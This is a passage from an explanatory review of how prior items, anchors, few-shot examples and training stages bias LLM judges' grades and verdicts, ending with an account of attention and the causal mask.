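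Chen and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B reversed direction in the longest batches, but the reversal is 0.05 points and barely significant (p = 0.049). Five queries showed significant assimilation and two showed significant contrast, so the safer conclusion is that the model had no consistent direction in those batches.

The scale defines each level in absolute terms, such as whether a passage contains the exact answer. That doesn't depend on the neighbouring passages, so a model that grades the same passage differently in different batches has made a mistake in at least one of them. The experiment can't show which, because the models never graded the middling passages alone. In all three setups, GPT-4's average grades were closer to the human grade of 2 after irrelevant passages than after strong ones, which suggests that the strong passages distorted its grades more.

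The experiment follows one from 2013, in which Scholer and colleagues found the same tendency in human assessors, who graded documents more generously if they had first seen documents of low relevance.

A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts that give the model a personality reduce threshold priming. It used GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, with 49 queries, middling passages that humans had graded 1 or 2, and four batch lengths. It reports only how often the prompts reduced the effect, not how large the effect was without them. It also measures the effect as an absolute difference, which hides the direction. The evidence on the size of threshold priming therefore still comes from the models of 2024.

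Contrast isn't universal either. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) examines systems in which AI agents see one another's contributions before answering. When judges were also shown these contributions, some rated an identical answer higher and others rated it lower. The direction of each judge's shift stayed the same when the researchers excluded ratings of answers from the judge's own model family.

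### Verdicts on 30 research proposals

Newer models also show contrast, at least when they accept or reject items in a long list. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 screen 30 research proposals. Each prompt contained all 30 in random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one by one. All three judges screened the same 200 orders, giving 6,000 verdicts per judge.

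Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came directly after a rejection and 66.6% of those directly after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

#### How much of the gap comes from shuffling

Shuffling a fixed set of items creates a gap of this kind even if the judge ignores its earlier verdicts, because each accepted item leaves a slightly smaller share of acceptable items among the rest. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 proposals and always rejects the other 10. The chance that the next proposal is accepted is 19 in 29 (65.5%) after an acceptance and 20 in 29 (69.0%) after a rejection.

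The gap in this example is 1/29, or 3.4 points, and would be the same for any number of acceptable proposals. It would be smaller if the judge's verdicts on a proposal varied from batch to batch. Shuffling alone could therefore produce up to about 3.4 of Gemini's 6.4 points, but it can't explain all of them, because the whole interval lies above 3.4.

Differences between batches can hide some of this contrast. If a judge is lenient in one call and strict in another, acceptances cluster in the lenient call, so they tend to follow other acceptances. The raw gap is therefore a poor measure of carryover.

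#### The carryover model

Li and Ding instead fit a model with a separate term for each of these influences:

logit of acceptance = item quality + carryover × previous verdict + first-position term + batch term

The previous verdict counts as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The first-position term applies only to the first proposal in a batch, which has no predecessor. The batch term makes all the verdicts in one call more lenient or stricter. Every proposal has its own quality term, which separates the effect of weaker remaining proposals from carryover.

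Suppose a proposal has a quality of 1, the carryover is −0.5 and the batch has average strictness. If the previous proposal was rejected, the logit is 1 and the chance of acceptance is 73%. If it was accepted, the logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the chance is 62%.

Gemini's fitted carryover was −0.529, close to the value in this example, so the effect on a borderline proposal is about twice the raw gap of 6.4 points. The raw gap also includes proposals that a judge accepts or rejects almost every time. Their acceptance rates barely change, which lowers the average.

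The carryover was also negative for the other two judges, and it extended further back. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts also depended on the verdict three places earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the terms for the last three verdicts were −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311. With these values, a proposal with a 73% chance of acceptance after three rejections has only a 32% chance after three acceptances.

Being first raised a proposal's chances with Claude (+1.879) and lowered them with Gemini (−0.528). Li and Ding used Claude's fitted values to calculate how often each of six equally good proposals would be accepted, counting only the carryover from the previous verdict. The first would be accepted 91% of the time. The second would be accepted only 42% of the time, because it nearly always follows an acceptance. The other four would be accepted 51% to 54% of the time.

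The batch term also mattered, especially for GPT-5.4-mini, where its variance was 1.173. A proposal that this judge accepts half the time in a typical batch would have a 75% chance of acceptance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. For this judge, the call a proposal appears in can affect its verdict as much as the previous verdict does.

To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and predicted how often acceptances and rejections would follow each other one, two and three places apart. The 95% prediction intervals were narrow and contained 34 of the 36 observed values. This supports the model as a description of the verdicts, but it doesn't show what happens inside the judges.

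Gemini's verdicts depended detectably only on the previous verdict. A judge might sensibly alternate to meet a quota if it assumed there was money for only some of the proposals, but each verdict would then depend on the total number of acceptances so far. A quota would also keep that total similar from batch to batch, and the batch terms show that it varied considerably. Gemini's pattern is closer to the alternation in court rulings and loan reviews, and its cause is just as uncertain. The carryover model includes the previous verdict but not the previous proposal's quality, so it can't separate contrast with a good proposal from a tendency to avoid repeating a verdict.

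### What shuffling and averaging can and cannot fix

A common response to order effects is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. Li and Ding show that this works for finding the best item. A better item has a higher chance of acceptance in any context, and shuffling gives all items similar contexts on average. The contexts differ slightly because no item follows itself, but this difference shrinks as the list grows. If the best item has a clear enough lead, it will have the highest average after enough batches.

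Comparing two groups of items, such as the outputs of two prompting methods, is harder. Suppose one group has two proposals with qualities of −3 and 1, and the other has two with a quality of −1 each, so both groups average −1. For simplicity, assume there is no carryover.

| Group | Qualities | Chances of acceptance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | −3 and 1 | 5% and 73% | 39% |
| Uniform | −1 and −1 | 27% and 27% | 27% |

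The varied group appears 12 percentage points better. Raising one proposal's quality from −1 to 1 increases its chance of acceptance by 46 points, but lowering another's from −1 to −3 reduces its chance by only 22, because chances can't fall below zero. When most proposals are good, the same effect makes the varied group look worse.

Adding more batches doesn't help, because the averages converge on 39% and 27%. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but very different spreads. Simple averaging favoured the more varied group in 83.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 98.1% with 150. A significance test that should have had a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 18.1% with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. Estimating the groups' qualities with the carryover model kept the false alarm rate at about 5%.

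The gap between 39% and 27% is misleading if it is reported as a difference in typical quality. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average of its items' logits, and by that definition the groups are equal. But the 12-point difference is real for someone who wants to know how many proposals from each group the judge would accept, because that depends on the average chance of acceptance.

Li and Ding also give a real example, in which the three judges decided in 160 shuffled batches whether links between technical terms, such as "false" and "discovery", were meaningful. Two statistical methods had proposed the links, and the comparison used 15 found only by GNC-lasso and 15 found only by the ordinary graphical lasso. An earlier human evaluation had favoured GNC-lasso.

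| Judge | Simple averaging | Carryover model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Favours GNC-lasso | Favours GNC-lasso |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No significant difference | Favours GNC-lasso |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favours the ordinary method (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²) | No significant difference |

Simply averaging Gemini's verdicts gave a result that contradicted the human evaluation and appeared nearly certain. But Gemini accepted 86% of the links overall and gave the same verdict every time on 60% of them, so its verdicts provided little evidence about which method was better.

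The example is weaker evidence than the simulations. The human evaluation comes from the 2020 paper in which Li and other colleagues introduced GNC-lasso, so it is not an independent standard. Also, if a judge accepts a link in all 160 batches, the data place no upper limit on the link's quality, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how extreme qualities can be. Because so many verdicts were unanimous, this assumption affects the estimates considerably.

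### Ratings given alone, in sequence and together

Earlier items can also change how a model uses the whole scale. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The ratings are not evidence that the models have feelings.

Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, gave their ratings in three ways. They rated each amount in a separate prompt, or one amount after another with their own earlier ratings in view, or all amounts together in one response. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model and described the ratings with a power law:

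strength of rating = scale × amount^exponent

Ten times the money gets a rating ten times as strong when the exponent is 1, but all amounts get nearly the same rating when it is near 0.

| How the models rated the amounts | Exponent | Effect of ten times the money |
|---|---|---|
| Each amount alone | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| In sequence, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong |
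| All amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as strong |

When the models rated each amount on its own, even small sums often got strong ratings. When other amounts were shown too, the ratings of small and large sums moved apart, which resembles a contrast effect. A second task, about rises and falls in share prices, gave the same ordering, with exponents of 0.26 to 0.43, 0.52 to 0.68 and 0.98 to 0.99.

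The comparison also changed how Kimi K2.5 rated gains relative to losses. The model gave a £1 gain a stronger rating than a £1 loss when it rated each on its own, but gave the loss a slightly stronger rating when it rated everything together.

The most likely cause is that the model compared the amounts, but the three versions differ in other ways. When the model rates all the amounts together, it writes one long numbered list, and that format may itself encourage it to spread its answers over the scale. The sequential ratings are better evidence of comparison because the model still answered one question at a time, although its prompt grew longer with each answer. The 30 runs also varied much more in the sequential version. In some, the ratings were almost proportional to the amounts, while in others every amount got nearly the same strong rating.

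None of these ratings is wrong in the way that a misgraded search result is, because nobody has defined how £5 should feel on a scale from −50 to +50. A rater who sees the full range of amounts also has better grounds for choosing a number. But a rating made alone is not comparable with one made in a list, so a company that switches from pointwise to batch judging to make fewer model calls may find that its scores change even if nothing else does.

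### Labelled examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt contains solved examples before the item the model has to judge. The model's answer usually moves towards the labels of those examples, an effect called assimilation.

The best-known evidence comes from *Calibrate Before Use*, in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled Positive or Negative and had it classify others. Reordering the four labelled reviews could change its accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

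They traced this to the model's tendency to predict the label that was more common among the examples and its tendency to repeat the label of the last ones. The second tendency could outweigh the first. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

The examples moved the model's threshold more than they impaired its ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt, the model called far too many reviews positive. Raising the probability required for a positive label from 50% to 68% would have let it classify 94% of the reviews correctly.

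A preference for the more common label can be reasonable. If the examples are a random sample, three positive reviews out of four are weak evidence that most reviews are positive. This doesn't justify favoring the last example's label over the more common one, since the order of a random sample carries no information.

Later work finds the preference for the common label in other models, but not to the same degree. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, repeats the test with four film reviews and finds a smaller effect in larger and instruction-tuned models. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read medical images diagnosed a disease more often when more of the examples showed it, and the increase was mostly near-linear.

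#### Examples for an LLM judge

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied the same question in a judge that checks answers to questions about videos. They gave Llama-3.1-8B four examples of accepted or rejected answers, then had it compare 200 answers from each of two datasets with the correct ones. They changed the examples but kept the answers being judged the same. Two people also judged every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

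| Accepted answers among the four examples | Judge's acceptance rate, NExT-QA | Judge's acceptance rate, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set of examples) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two (second set of examples) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Giving the judge three accepted examples raised its acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but three rejected examples did not lower it. On NExT-QA, the judge with three accepted examples wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. A developer who used such examples would report that a video model had improved when it had not.

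Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a general tendency to accept answers, which rejected examples would first have to cancel. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. With balanced examples, the judge accepted about 55% of the NExT-QA answers, slightly fewer than the human annotators did. The rise to 86% is a shift of about 1.6 on the logit scale. An equal shift downwards would have cut the rate to about 20%, so the rate had plenty of room to fall.

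The set with three accepted examples may have been unusual in some other way, since it was the only set of its kind and contained a different mix of question types. In tests with a single example, accepted examples also led to higher scores than rejected ones, by 5.1 points on one dataset and 7.4 on the other. But scores from different single examples ranged over as much as 18 points, so a few examples are not enough to establish that accepted examples raise scores.

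#### Examples that set the scale

When a judge gives marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the user may want assimilation to the examples. A marking scheme rarely makes clear how good an essay must be to earn 60%, and a marked essay helps show this. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 marked 55 physics essays too harshly when the prompt had no marked examples. Adding examples brought their marks much closer to the human distribution.

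The examples didn't help the models recognise the better essays. With them, the rank correlation between each model's marks and the human marks was between −0.02 and 0.11, which is practically zero. The human markers also disagreed considerably about the order, so no judge could have matched the human ranking closely. Still, the result shows that marks can look right as a group and be almost unrelated to the merits of each essay.

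The choice and order of examples also affect grades. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), models estimated the grades of reference essays one at a time and were told the correct grade after each estimate. Very good or very bad reference essays skewed the models' later grades towards those of the most recent examples. A fixed set ordered from best to worst lowered the grades, which is consistent with the last example having the most influence.

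A test of accuracy can miss such shifts. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had a judge rate four answers to the same question in separate calls, and added the same scored example to all four prompts. The share of questions on which the best answer got the highest score rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, whether the example was good or bad, and the gain vanished once they averaged eight scores per answer. If the example raised or lowered all four scores equally, the winner would stay the same and accuracy would not change.

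### Several scores for the same text

Assimilation also appears when a judge rates several qualities of one text in a single response. The effect resembles the pull of an earlier grader's score in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, except that the judge wrote the earlier score itself.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Coherence means the sentences fit together, and consistency means the facts match the article. A summary can have one without the other, and the correlation between experts' scores for the two was 0.315. For GPT-4 it was 0.979, so its consistency score added almost no information to its coherence score.

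The comparison with experts doesn't show how much of this comes from writing the scores in one response. GPT-4 might form one general impression of a summary and give similar scores even in separate calls. Researchers who study human graders call this the halo effect. Comparing these scores with scores from separate calls would show how much each explanation contributes.

A second experiment by Stureborg and colleagues changed the order in which GPT-3.5 scored the qualities of each summary. When it scored coherence first, its coherence scores had a correlation of 0.400 with the experts' (by Kendall's tau, which compares rankings). The correlation was 0.359 when coherence came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. The drop is modest, but the summaries and the definition of coherence were the same, and only the scores written beforehand had changed.

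## What pretraining and fine-tuning contribute

Anchoring and order effects resemble human biases, and the usual explanation is that models inherit them from people. *CogBias* (2026) starts from this idea, that human text is full of cognitive biases and models learn from human text, although it attributes some biases to later training. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

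1. During pretraining, a model learns the regularities of human text.
2. That text records judgments shifted by anchors and by order.
3. So the model makes judgments that shift in the same way.

The first premise just describes pretraining, but the second is less certain. To learn that an earlier number pulls an estimate toward it, a model needs text that contains both. Accounts of haggling do, since they give the asking price and the final price. But other text can record biased judgments without showing what biased them. A published grade rarely comes with the mark a colleague had already written on the essay, and a table of results often omits the order in which the judges saw the performers. The conclusion also assumes that instruction tuning and other later training leave the learned pattern in place.

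### Imitation, memory and a habit of relevance

The claim that models inherit anchoring can mean that they have learned to imitate it from many examples of people's estimates following the numbers around them. It can also mean that they have memorised published experiments. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may reproduce the published result when a prompt resembles the experiment.

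The last possibility is that a model learns to treat nearby numbers as relevant, because in ordinary text they usually are. If a paragraph mentions 300 metres and then discusses the height of a tower, the height is probably close to 300 metres. A model could learn this habit even if every author in its training data had perfect judgment. It would then make mistakes only when someone puts an irrelevant number where a relevant one would normally be.

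| Version | New questions | Openly random numbers | Other biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Anchoring in situations like those in the text | Little effect, since text rarely records estimates made after random numbers | Common human biases, in the human direction |
| Memory | Little anchoring | An effect mainly in retellings of famous experiments | Only biases with famous experiments |
| Habit of relevance | Anchoring, especially when the model is unsure | An effect, unless the model has also learned to discount such numbers | No prediction for biases that don't involve nearby information |

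Memory of the original experiment is the easiest explanation to test, and the evidence is mostly against it. *Anchors in the Machine* replaced the anchors of 10 and 65 in the United Nations question with other pairs 55 points apart, and the estimates of its six small models mostly still moved towards the anchors. Small models' estimates also move towards the slot-machine numbers in SynAnchors, whose questions are new. Memory may still contribute to results on the original experiment, so a test that uses only famous questions is weak evidence about anchoring in general.

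### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

An early study suggested that much of the problem comes from later training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with tuned versions on three biases, none of which was anchoring:

- The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but switch to the $3,000 when both chances are four times as high and the smaller prize becomes certain.
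- Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is plausible.
- The decoy effect is a shift towards an option after someone adds a third that is clearly worse than it.

The bias score is the share of test prompts on which the model picks the expected option, minus the share on control prompts. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's choices shift in the same direction as people's. For belief bias, the control prompts use made-up words, so the model can't rely on plausibility. The table gives separate scores for logically valid and invalid arguments, and for decoys that favour the more expensive product and those that favour the cheaper one.

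| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Decoy, expensive | Decoy, cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
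| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger in every tuned model, although the rise in T5's certainty score was not significant. The decoy results were mixed.

A bias score near zero doesn't prove that a base model is unbiased, because the model may not have understood the task. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. This strong position bias leaves little room for any other bias to affect its choices.

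The certainty score of Mistral's base version rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated questions to show the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. The tuned version scored about the same without examples. The bias was apparently present after pretraining but showed only when the prompt demonstrated how to answer. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so the 2023 study did not establish where the biases come from.

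### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of the base model, the instruction data and chance. They used two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, while T5's developers had used Flan, which contains more than 1,000 kinds of language task. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on both datasets.

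They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing twelve tuned models. A seed fixes the random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. To save money, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

They then measured 32 biases in each model: the certainty effect, belief bias and the 30 biases in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, which include anchoring. These scores also run from −1 to 1.

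#### How much depends on chance

Changing only the random seed moved the bias scores slightly more than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some biases were near zero with one seed and strong with another, so a difference between one base model and one tuned model could easily be due to chance rather than tuning. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the patterns largely survive retraining, but correlations of this size account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation between biases.

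#### What the clustering shows

A model's 32 scores form its bias profile, and the distance between two models' profiles measures how much their biases differ. If the biases came from the instruction data, the models tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar profiles, whatever their base model. If the biases came from pretraining, the OLMo models should have similar profiles, whatever data they were tuned on.

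Itzhak and colleagues compared these groupings using the silhouette score, among other measures. For each model, it is

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The scores are then averaged over all models. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that the grouping explains nothing.

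| Grouping | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by base model worked best, and an algorithm that looked for two groups without knowing how the models had been trained did no better on the silhouette score. With a more detailed profile of 6,000 scores, one for each scenario, grouping by instruction data was also better than chance but weaker than grouping by base model (0.034 against 0.066). These results are the evidence for the claim in the paper's title that the base model largely determines the profile and fine-tuning shifts it somewhat.

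Models with different base models were 12% further apart than models with the same base model, while models with different instruction data were 4% further apart than models with the same data. These differences are modest in absolute terms, and most of the variation remains within the groups.

The result is also compatible with the 2023 study. Exchanging datasets compares one kind of instruction tuning with another, so it doesn't show how a tuned model differs from an untuned one. Both datasets could strengthen a bias that the base model already has. Tuning would then raise the scores, while the base model determined which biases rose. Tuning also doesn't always move a model toward the human bias. OLMo's score for belief bias on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original tuning, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50.

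#### Base model or training text

The main gap in the inheritance argument is that the base models, OLMo and T5, differ in size and architecture as well as training text. Unlike OLMo, T5 processes the prompt with one part of the network and generates its output with another. The clustering can't show which of these differences produced the two profiles, and architecture alone could create some position bias.

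A second comparison partly addresses this by using six tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are closer to each other in size and design. Grouping the six by base model again worked better than grouping them by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014 respectively. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best-scoring split would come up by chance one time in ten.

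### From 32 biases to anchoring

A pattern across 32 biases need not hold for each of them. These are the anchoring scores of the twelve models:

| Base model | Instruction data | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The average anchoring score is 0.06 for OLMo and 0.17 for T5, but about 0.12 for either instruction dataset. Anchoring therefore fits the general pattern, in which the base model seems to matter and the choice of instruction data does not. But the scores vary so much between seeds that a t-test on the twelve models gives p ≈ 0.08 for the difference between the base models. If only the third seed had been used, T5 tuned on Tulu-2 would have appeared immune to anchoring.

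The benchmark's anchor is also a question about what the manager intends to allocate, not an openly random number, so the scores may partly reflect how readily each model follows suggestions.

#### The same model before and after tuning

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* tests this more directly, with slot-machine numbers and 100 factual questions. The models chose from nine candidate answers, and the researchers averaged over 20 random orders so that position bias would largely cancel out. The table shows how far each anchor moved the average estimate, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest candidates. The last column gives the share of questions on which the low anchor lowered the estimate and the high anchor raised it.

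| Model | Low anchor | High anchor | Both in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11.2 | +13.4 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −14.1 | +20.2 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −3.5 | +4.2 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −6.3 | +2.3 | 58% |

Both base models followed the anchors, so anchoring does not require instruction tuning. Tuning increased the average shift in three of the four comparisons but made its direction less reliable in both models, as Owusu and Feldman also found with low anchors. The two base models differed more from each other than either did from its own tuned version, which again suggests that the base model matters most. However, the comparison covers only two families and does not show which part of pretraining is responsible.

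Order effects also appear before instruction tuning, as GPT-3's base models showed in the decoy test and with Zhao and colleagues' labelled film reviews.

### Evidence against simple inheritance

Framing is a bias in which people choose differently depending on how the same option is described, for example as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, framing had the opposite effect on seven recent models, and three other biases also tended to run opposite to the human direction. These results count against simple imitation as an explanation, because models that only imitated people should show the other common human biases too.

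Both studies took their framing tests from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, so their results can be compared. The older OLMo models that Itzhak and colleagues tuned had average framing scores of 0.47 and 0.52, in the human direction, while the seven recent models averaged −0.34. The studies used different samples and scoring formulas, but a change of sign is hard to explain by scoring alone. Perhaps models first acquire the human pattern, and more intensive later training then reverses some biases. Nobody has tested this by following one model through that training.

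Older models did not show every human effect either. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found several in GPT-3, but not anchoring. One of those it found was priming, in which one word makes related words come to mind more easily. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most wrong answers to reasoning problems were not the mistakes that people typically make. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

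#### Errors that disappeared in ChatGPT

The best-known case of a human-like error disappearing comes from Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They gave ten OpenAI models and 455 people problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it fills half the cave after 59 days, but many people answer 30. The researchers wrote 150 new problems so that the models could not have memorized the solutions.

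| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Writing out the reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When told to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% of the questions right and gave the wrong answer they were designed to prompt on 10%. The change was similar on another 50 questions, each containing a hidden false assumption. GPT-3 identified the false assumption in 18% of them and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

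In an earlier version of their paper *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) argue that human training text only partly explains GPT-3's errors, because the errors also appeared on new problems. This rules out memorization but not imitation, since a model can apply a pattern learned from text to problems it has never seen.

The disappearance of the errors in ChatGPT is stronger evidence. ChatGPT also learned from human text, so learning from people doesn't make their errors permanent. OpenAI has published too little about the models to show whether pretraining, fine-tuning or size removed the errors.

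Anchoring won't necessarily disappear in the same way. A model can learn a method that always solves the bat-and-ball problem, but no method always gives the right estimate of an obscure quantity, so a model that doesn't know the answer still has to rely on whatever is in the prompt.

The weakest models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested also provide some support for the habit of relevance. Several small versions of GPT-3 solved about 15% of the problems, and nearly all of those were of a type where the answer is the number that appears most often in the question. The models also tended to repeat that number in other tasks, where it was wrong. This looks more like a crude rule that the answer is probably a number already in the text than a misjudgment copied from humans.

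A subtler form of the same rule would explain why anchoring stays in the human direction when other biases reverse, and why gpt-oss-120b followed anchors almost completely on Bose's invented quantities. The rule doesn't predict how much weight a model will give to a number labelled as random. That would depend on what else the model has learned. So far the habit of relevance fits the results best, but mainly because it predicts less than the imitation explanation does.

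### Tracing a bias through training

Studies have traced other biases to different stages of training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that models' geopolitical bias arises after pretraining, although it is commonly blamed on biased training text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models, which score other models' answers, get value biases from the pretrained models they are built on. Those built on Llama and those built on Gemma kept the differing value preferences of their base models, although more training on human preferences reduced the gap.

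Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested OLMo-3-7B at four stages of training. They asked it to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and then put each question in 30 everyday settings. They called a strong preference deep if it persisted across these settings and shallow if it did not. After instruction tuning, for instance, the model named the monarch butterfly in almost every setting, but its preference for the number 42 largely disappeared when the setting changed.

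| Stage | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| All later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Deep preferences were mostly present after pretraining, while shallow ones kept accumulating. This separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more clearly than the clustering does, because the base model is the same throughout. But it concerns favourite answers, and a model can have those without being anchored by numbers. The same four versions of OLMo-3 are public, so researchers could measure anchoring at each stage with random numbers and several wordings.

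Even that would show only when anchoring appears, not what in the text produces it. No study has yet removed anchored judgments from a training corpus and trained a model on the rest. Such a model should show much less anchoring if the cause is imitation, but little change if the cause is the habit of relevance. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but judged it too expensive. The anchored judgments would also be hard to find, because a sale price doesn't show what the buyer would have paid without seeing the asking price.

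Training small models on artificial text would avoid both problems. In one corpus, the number before each question would be close to the answer, and in another it would be random. Neither corpus would contain human misjudgments. If learning that nearby numbers are usually relevant is enough to cause anchoring, only the model trained on the first corpus should follow irrelevant numbers. A third corpus could mix both kinds of number and label them, to test whether a model learns to ignore those labelled random, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly did in Jhang's experiment.

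## How the prompt produces these effects inside the model

An anchor can shift an answer only if information about it reaches the point where the model computes that answer. Training determines much of how this happens, but the shift occurs while the model processes the prompt. The network's design gives early text extra influence, and components that form during training copy material from earlier in the prompt. These mechanisms partly explain primacy and assimilation, but they don't explain contrast.

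### Attention and the causal mask

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information between tokens through a calculation called attention. Each layer updates every token's internal values using a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the tokens match. Each layer performs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads.

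A rule called the causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. Without this rule, a model being trained to predict the next token could copy that token from its input. The rule also makes the order of a prompt matter. If a prompt contains two essays, the tokens of the second can use information from the first, but not the reverse. Only the last token can use information from the whole prompt, and the model computes its next word from that token's values.

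Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each one gives equal weight to every token it can use. In the first layer, the first token can use only itself, so it doesn't change. The second becomes half first token and half second, and the third becomes one third of each. In the second layer, the third token averages these three mixtures:

first token's share = 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61

second token's share = 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.28

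third token's share = 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11

The first token gains because its information reaches the end both directly and through the second token. A third layer would raise its share to 0.79 and leave the second and third tokens with 0.18 and 0.04. The calculation does not depend on what the tokens mean or on anything people have written, so a model could favour early text even if its training data contained no human bias.

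Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses the same averaging to describe a network before training, when its attention weights are still nearly equal. Let x be a token's position in a long prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After H layers, its influence relative to the average token is

influence = (ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every token has the same influence. With two, a token 1% of the way into the prompt has 4.6 times the average influence, one in the middle has 0.69 times the average, and one at the end has almost none.

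### Why the first token does not take over

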